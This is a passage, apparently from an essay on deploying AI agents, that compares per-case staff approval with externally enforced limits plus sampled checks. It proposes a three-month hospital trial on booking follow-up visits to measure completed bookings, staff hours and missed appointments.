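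The type of oversight probably matters more than the amount. A hospital may be willing to start using an agent if staff approve each case, but this takes more staff time as cases increase, which later restricts expansion. Limits enforced outside the agent take most of the work to set up and very little per case, which is why the Saudi plant can let its agents make adjustments all day.

A hospital could test this by having two similar departments use the same agent for low-risk work, such as booking follow-up visits. In one department, a nurse would approve every booking. In the other, the agent could book only certain types of visit within certain dates, and a nurse would check a sample of the bookings. After three months, the hospital could compare completed bookings, total staff hours and missed appointments. HonorHealth, whose agents had not yet spread beyond their first departments, would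 be well placed to try it.
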